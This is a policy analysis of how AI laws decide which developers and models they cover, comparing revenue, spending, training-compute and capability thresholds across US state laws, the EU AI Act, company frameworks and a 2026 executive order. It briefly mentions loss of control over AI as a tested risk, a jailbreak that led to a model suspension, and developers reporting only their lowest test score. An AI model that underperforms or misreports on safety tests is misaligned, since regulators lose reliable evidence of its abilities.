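Other dangers come from the company's conduct, which a rule about the properties of models would not address. The company might fail to protect a new training method, which a hostile state then steals. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal check on such failures.

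Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to medicines, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. US regulators approve medicines one at a time, and once a pill has left the factory, its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, which is why many rules apply to the bank itself.

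Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. But this isn't independent support, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among the paper's 48 authors.

These points justify duties that cover the whole company. They don't show that a company's size should decide whether the duties apply, because a law could place the same duties on anyone who trains a sufficiently large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step. They argue for a company-based trigger on the grounds that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models, and that legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily. They also warn that a trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

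Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could instead use spending on computing power alone, or combine the two measures. Covered developers might then have to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or running, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

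A spending threshold still needs a definition of the spending that counts. The sample law counts work on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", which is about as vague as "general-purpose". Companies would also have to decide which salaries and failed experiments to include. These choices could determine whether a company that spends $900 million a year meets the threshold, though they matter little for one that spends $10 billion.

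### Small developers and borrowed models

In June 2025, a few weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that generic developer-level thresholds were usually undesirable. Small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as fairly small by headcount, and a company-size threshold could cover a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

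A threshold on AI research spending avoids the problems with headcount and with large firms in other industries. Bommasani and colleagues warn mainly about customary business measures that ignore the specifics of AI. But a spending threshold could still miss a small company that finds a cheaper way to build a powerful model.

Small companies can also build on other developers' models. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can fine-tune it for much less than it cost to train. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities.

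Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread in this way, until models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They reply that the leading companies would still pose risks and need special rules. For everyone else, they favour heavy spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models. They worry that strict controls on who may have a model would threaten personal liberty, and they admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

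This defence is reasonable if the aim is to learn about new risks early, which they consider perhaps the main task of regulation for now. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to prevent many people from having a particular ability.

They are more confident that evasion can be handled. A company might split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion, but courts and regulators can already treat firms under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, such a split would also be easy to notice.

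### The $500 million revenue line

Laws in three US states set thresholds for both the model and the developer. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, a company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

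Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028.

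The revenue threshold also affects enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large developers. California's penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large developers, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Smaller frontier developers in both states have to report incidents but don't face these fines if they fail to.

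The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both tests, so the revenue threshold can only reduce the number of companies covered. The table applies the state laws and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law to five hypothetical companies.

| Company | Trained a model above the compute threshold? | Revenue | AI research spending | Duties under the state laws | Covered by the sample law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
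| Leading AI company | Yes | $20 billion | $15 billion | All | Yes |
| Startup with rich investors and no product | Yes | None | $1.5 billion | Lighter ones only | Yes |
| Retailer that has trained one large model | Yes | $100 billion | $400 million | All | No |
| Bank using small models | No | $50 billion | $300 million | None | No |
| Small firm that fine-tunes a published model | No | $10 million | $5 million | Probably none | No |

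The bank example shows that the model test removes one of Bommasani and colleagues' objections, since high revenue alone doesn't bring a company under these laws. The startup example shows a weakness of the revenue threshold. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, an amount investors could easily provide. SB 53 requires officials to keep the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies, but revenue measures sales, and a company can have billions of dollars in cash before it sells anything.

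New York's first version would have treated the startup differently. According to JD Supra, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It also counted some distilled models as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in computing power. But the $100 million condition applied to their developers too, so the first version would not have covered a small firm that distilled a single model for $6 million.

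Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's. New York gave up a measure closer to the activity it wanted to regulate, but companies got the same definitions in both states, which avoids the patchwork of rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared.

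None of these laws deals well with the small firm in the last row. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a firm that adapts someone else's model would probably fall outside it. California's legislators knew about the wider gap and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

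The revenue threshold will matter more as training gets cheaper. Only a handful of models are now above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed compute threshold would cover many more developers, while the revenue threshold would limit the audit and framework requirements to the larger ones. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

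### How class does on the six questions

Controlling AI by class works best when the use defines the harm. A ban on generating intimate images without consent closely matches the harm, and it won't go out of date when chips or algorithms improve. Investigators can often check a product by trying it. The ban also puts little burden on other developers, as long as it doesn't cover every image generator. Makers can still relabel a product, so the definition has to depend on more than its advertised purpose.

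Revenue and spending are also fairly practical measures. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and auditors can check the accounts. A high threshold exempts small firms, and inflation lowers its real value only slowly. But neither figure tracks harm well, because a company doesn't become more dangerous when its revenue passes $500 million, and a dangerous model is no safer when a small firm has it.

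Controlling AI by kind of model, use or developer is hardest when harm increases gradually with capability. One general-purpose model might help an attacker break into a poorly protected website, while a later one might help the same attacker shut down a power grid. Both models belong to the same class, have the same use, and may come from the same company. Banning the class would remove a lot of harmless software, but allowing it would permit the more dangerous model.

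Lawmakers can use a class to decide who should test and report, but someone still has to measure how dangerous each model is. SB 53 gives much of that work to the companies. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

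## Training compute as a proxy for a model's capability

A law aimed at dangerous models needs some way to identify them, and testing every model would be slow and expensive. Most frontier AI laws use training compute as an initial filter. The thresholds in force or under discussion span a factor of 1,000.

| Training compute | Source of the figure | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Suggests that a model is general-purpose |
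| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law | Brings testing and audit duties, if the developer is also large |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a draft federal bill | Makes a general-purpose model a "frontier model" |

### How lawmakers arrived at the figures

The lowest figure, 10²³ FLOP, has the clearest origin. It is roughly what a developer needs to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large data set, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's draft had used 10²², which would have covered more models. The final figure is only indicative, so a versatile model below it may still count as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* points out that the guidelines aren't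 legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act sets the EU's 10²⁵ figure but allows for exceptions and updates. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also change the figure by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, if algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for its rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

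The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. California and Illinois used the same figure, and New York adopted California's wording in March 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also use the figure in their draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would stop states from passing their own laws on the development of frontier models.

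The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The 10²⁶ figure seems to have spread mainly by imitation, as the 250-gram drone limit did. Modest rules were also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter law with a lower compute threshold. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could amplify the other three. They would also have to engage an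 independent evaluator, and the government could block or deter dangerous deployments.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws like California's no longer suffice. Its main example is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026. That is a reason for stricter duties, but it doesn't explain why they should start at 10²⁵. The framework attributes the scope to Anthropic's current understanding of what dangerous models require, but shows no calculation.

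### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure. This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model.

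An outsider who doesn't know the model's size could estimate its training compute from chip-hours instead. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time for this model. At the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The true total is only about a third of that, because the chips spent much of the time waiting for data or for one another. An inspector with only the rental records therefore also needs to know how efficiently the developer used the chips.

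California's definition counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid it by training with integers. Neither California nor the EU gives more weight to operations on longer numbers, whereas the chip export rules count a 16-bit operation as twice an 8-bit one.

Both laws count more compute than the first training run uses. The EU Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) list pre-training, generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning before release. California's law adds up the compute for the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first run and 2 × 10²⁵ for later training would cross California's 10²⁶ threshold during the later training.

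### Models built from other models

Someone who modifies another company's model may have used only a small part of the total compute. The EU guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that this rule applies only to modifiers other than the original developer, whose own fine-tuned version still counts as the same model.

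One third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model, as much as the EU's threshold for a new model, without meeting the one-third criterion.

If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier of Llama who didn't know its compute would face a threshold almost four times lower than one who did. Anyone who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model by modifying it must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

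Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another company uses that model's answers to train a smaller one. If generating the answers and training on them take 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller model falls below both the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds, although it may have inherited much of the larger model's ability. The EU's recital counts generating synthetic data but doesn't list training the model that generated it. New York dropped its provision on distilled models in March 2026.

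A distilled model usually loses some of the original's ability. If the loss is mostly in other skills, it does little to reassure a regulator worried about one dangerous skill. The Center for Data Innovation lists other shortcuts, including pruning (removing parameters) and quantization (storing each parameter with fewer bits).

Companies may benefit greatly from following closely behind the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Besides distillation, followers can adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, use the same training tasks, or steal secrets. These are one analyst's rough estimates, but they suggest that the compute the first developer needed is a poor guide to what the next one will need.

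### From compute to capability

The case for a compute threshold rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers use more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and 1.69 is the part that no amount of training would remove. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.80 at 10²⁶. Ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the loss that training can still remove. (The largest model in the study took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so these figures are extrapolations.)

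Scaling laws predict a model's loss well from its training compute when developers keep using the same methods, but they don't show which abilities the model gains when its loss falls from 1.85 to 1.80. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) used the results of smaller models to predict those of models with ten times the compute. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score on a large set of tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. A dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, is more like an individual task than like the average.

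OpenAI published loss figures in November 2026 as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same kind of measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once it moved to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Microsoft reported 0.819 for one of its models on the same test, close to the figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A fairly small improvement in loss thus coincided with a large change in what the models could do. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account but doubts that it proves a causal link, since many other things about the models were improving at the same time.

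Compute is a less reliable proxy when the models come from different developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. The formula therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. The EU's threshold would cover the Llama model but not V3, which would be covered only if the Commission designated it on other grounds.

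Training compute can be a poor guide to capability even among one company's models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier and was generally weaker. Epoch had to estimate because OpenAI doesn't publish the totals. It attributed the difference to OpenAI putting more of its effort into post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason through problems and follow instructions.

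OpenAI's loss figures fit that explanation. Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The figures may be slightly off, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and used little test data. But GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, so pre-training wouldn't explain most of the improvement even if the measurement error were large.

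Some of the extra ability also comes from computation at the time of use, which training thresholds don't include. Training compute is a fairly good guide to which of two models is stronger if the same developer built them in the same way. It is much less reliable for comparing models from different companies or years, which are the comparisons a law has to make.

### From capability to harm

Even a perfect measure of general capability would not be enough to determine a model's risk. Two models with the same training compute and general capability can differ greatly in risk because of choices their developers make. One developer may remove dangerous biology texts from the training data, have the model refuse certain requests, or limit who has access. These measures don't change the total training compute by much.

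Theft changes the risk without changing the model. Anthropic notes in its framework that a model that is safe to deploy is no longer safe if someone can steal it. The thief can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to train away its refusals. Anthropic therefore asks developers to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, which requires evidence about the developer as well as the model.

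The effect also depends on who uses the model and how well others can defend themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in an essay that AI systems can be the best defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously (described in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous if attackers get it first than if the software's owners do.

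Braga and Cook could measure the effect of calibre because they had data on hundreds of shootings, including the outcome of each. A similar study of training compute would need many recorded harms traced to particular models, and reliable compute figures for those models. Until such records exist, a compute threshold can pick out models that are likely to be capable, but it can't predict how much harm they will do.

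### How quickly a fixed number loses its meaning

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(r)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10²⁶ FLOP capability needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years |

The lowest of these rates is close to a published estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year, so a tenfold reduction in compute could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

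They measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out most of the later gains from post-training. The rates of 6 and 16 are assumptions that show the effect of total progress faster than their estimate. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to the EU's threshold in about two years, little more than the time it takes to pass and apply a law.

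Comparing two models isn't enough to establish how fast training efficiency improves. DeepSeek released V3 about five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and trained it with about 11.5 times less compute. If that pace were typical, efficiency would improve about 350-fold in a year. The gap more likely arose because Meta chose a simple design and DeepSeek chose a highly efficient one.

A single yearly rate may also hide differences between large and small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In an example with invented numbers, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real methods behave like this, researchers who measure progress with small experiments will underestimate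 how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling for training runs near a legal threshold.

Developers keep training models with more compute, so more models cross any fixed threshold. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Epoch AI projects that the number of such models will rise from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030, almost doubling every year.

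Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, separately forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶, each with 90 percent confidence. The two forecasts are broadly compatible, and both depend on companies continuing to increase their spending.

A fixed threshold therefore produces more of both kinds of error over time. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP two years ago can now be trained to the same abilities with less compute, which puts it below the threshold. The threshold also covers more and more models that are well behind the current frontier.

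### The dispute over 10²⁵

On 30 November 2026, after Amodei had called for federal AI legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train the leading models. He argued that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, and that the richest companies could absorb that cost most easily.

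His figure of 100 shows how far the threshold is below the frontier, but it doesn't show that the models in between are harmless. Last year's leading models did not become safer when better ones appeared. Tests are needed to find out whether a model at 10²⁵ FLOP can help someone carry out a serious attack.

The objection about cost is stronger, though it applies more to a compute threshold alone than to Anthropic's framework. A startup that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would be exempt from the framework's duties if it had $50 million in revenue and spent $100 million on research. Companies just above the revenue line have the most reason to complain. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 1.7 percent of the revenue of a company with $600 million in AI sales and 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion.

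Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, it is not very convincing to argue, as defenders of compute thresholds often do, that the cost of large runs automatically spares small firms. In Anthropic's framework, the revenue and spending tests protect small firms far more than the compute figure does, but they also exempt a small firm whose model is dangerous.

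Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it would have to comply but could also afford to. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that the company has taken to Congress and says represents the framework's proposals. Under the draft, a federal judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

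### A first filter or a measure of risk

Researchers disagree less about compute than their conclusions suggest. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that current compute thresholds are shortsighted and will likely fail to reduce risk. She says the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Evidence from DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5, both later than her paper, supports her claim about the relationship between compute and risk.

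Heim and Koessler also regard compute as a crude proxy for risk and defend it only as an initial filter. Bommasani and colleagues consider it the most attractive measure of development cost at present, but would combine it with other measures for most purposes. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law paper on compute's shortcomings as a measure, lists other possible measures, including benchmark results, revenue, number of users and number of parameters.

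The disagreement is mainly about how many dangerous models a filter may miss. If the filter catches a harmless model, later tests or a rebuttal can correct the mistake, with some burden on the developer. But a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested, so the mistake may never be corrected. That is a reason to set the threshold low and make it easy for developers to get harmless models exempted, as the EU has tried to do with 10²⁵ FLOP and the right to rebut.

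California instead sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with no such right. Developers have less to argue about, and fewer have to comply, but officials depend more on the number being right. This is acceptable while the duties consist mostly of publishing and reporting. If a state added the power to block a model, it would need either a lower threshold or another way to cover models below it.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

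Regulators could adjust the compute threshold over time. They could use an indexed threshold, which falls each year as training becomes more efficient, to keep covering the same level of capability, or a relative threshold, which is tied to the largest training run, to keep covering the models nearest the frontier.

In the next table, all three kinds of threshold start at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run starts at 10²⁷. The indexed threshold falls to a third of its previous value each year. The relative threshold stays at a tenth of the largest run, which grows 4.5-fold each year. That is the average growth rate implied by a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years.

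| Years from the start | Fixed | Indexed | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, the indexed and relative thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500, so choosing between them matters far more than choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ today.

Whether to lower the compute threshold over time depends on the harm. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, that skill is just as dangerous when every company has it, so the threshold has to fall as less compute is needed to reach it. But a falling threshold soon covers universities and small firms, and after a few years the regulator may not be able to supervise everyone above it. If that happens, spending on defences, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, becomes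 more useful than covering more developers.

A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants early warning of abilities that no model has had before. It also keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition that keeps the number of covered models small, and wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to base it on dangerous capabilities. Those aims may conflict, because the number of models with a dangerous capability can grow even if the number near the frontier doesn't.

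Legal procedure limits how quickly a threshold can change. The European Commission can amend its figure itself, while California's officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. At the rates in the efficiency table, a threshold reviewed yearly would be between 3 and 16 times too high by the next review.

Pachocki has proposed tracking log-perplexity as well, as a basis for shared safety standards. Log-perplexity measures the result of training rather than the resources used, so it would reflect efficiency gains that a compute total misses. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, called it much better than compute alone for this reason. It still omits post-training, and companies that split text into tokens differently can't compare their scores directly. Microsoft could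 make a direct comparison only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. Developers also don't know the figure until pre-training is under way, so a rule that has to apply before training begins would still need an estimate of compute.

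## Thresholds on measured capability

A regulator or company can use training compute to pick out models worth testing, but a rule about a particular danger eventually needs a test of the ability that creates the danger. To turn that test into a threshold, the regulator or company has to name a task tied to the harm, fix the test conditions, set a pass mark and decide what a developer must do if its model passes.

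Suppose a regulator is worried about break-ins to company networks. The test task might be to take control of a simulated network, with standard software tools, ten hours and $1,000 of computing per attempt. A model that succeeded in at least three of ten attempts would cross the threshold, and its developer would then have to restrict access to it and notify the regulator.

Each of these choices affects which models the rule covers. If the simulated network has no defences, many harmless models may pass the test. If testers give the model vague instructions or badly designed tools, they will miss abilities that a patient attacker would find. A model that fails with $1,000 of computing may succeed with $10,000, so the test should allow at least as much as a likely attacker could afford.

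The number of attempts matters because results vary by chance. If the threshold is three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 percent has a 32 percent chance of reaching it, while a model with a true rate of 40 percent has a 17 percent chance of missing it. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, the chance of each error is below 2 percent. If developers could run the ten-attempt test five times and report only the lowest score, a model with a 40 percent success rate would escape the rule about 60 percent of the time.

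### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to such harm, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes. The framework describes both levels separately for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, so the two companies' levels are easiest to compare in that area.

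| Level | Who gets help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | A novice with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological one without human help |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
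| Anthropic CB-2 | Capable groups, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources | Make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

The levels are similar, but OpenAI also specifies a baseline, comparing the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. A baseline of today's tools would include the previous AI model, so each new model might seem to add only a little. Novices could then become much more capable over several models without any single model reaching the threshold.

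OpenAI's threshold depends on whether the help is "meaningful", and Anthropic's on whether the model can "significantly" help. Test scores inform these judgements, but neither company gives a pass mark, so someone at the company has to decide whether the model meets the threshold.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

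In February 2026, OpenAI applied its High level in cybersecurity to a launch for the first time, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group has access to the full abilities. The Critical level therefore triggered safeguards but did not prevent the release.

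Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. But it wrote in its June 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording of CB-2. The two statements are consistent because CB-2 also requires the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes. An outsider could agree with Anthropic about every test result and still disagree about whether Mythos 5 meets that condition.

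A law would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's precautionary approach to GPT-5.3-Codex treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. The opposite rule would leave a model uncovered until someone proved it had the dangerous capability. For severe harms that are hard to test, this choice can matter more than where the threshold is set.

### A classified threshold

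Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the government set its own capability threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

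The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, but doesn't need their agreement.

The order does not require anyone to publish the tests, the threshold or the names of covered models. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored. The order contains no appeal procedure, and under its general provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. That clause doesn't remove any rights a developer has under other laws.

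The formal consequences of being covered are light. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a developer can decline the programme but not the label. His reading of the order is fair for models that the NSA can already use, including those with public parameters. To test an unreleased model, the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation. A developer that refused access might therefore avoid the label until release, the point by which the government most wants to have finished testing.

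The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this kind of refusal as a possible gap in coverage, along with criteria that turn out too narrow and a review too short to find the risks. The order also measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at hacking.

### What the government did next

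Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

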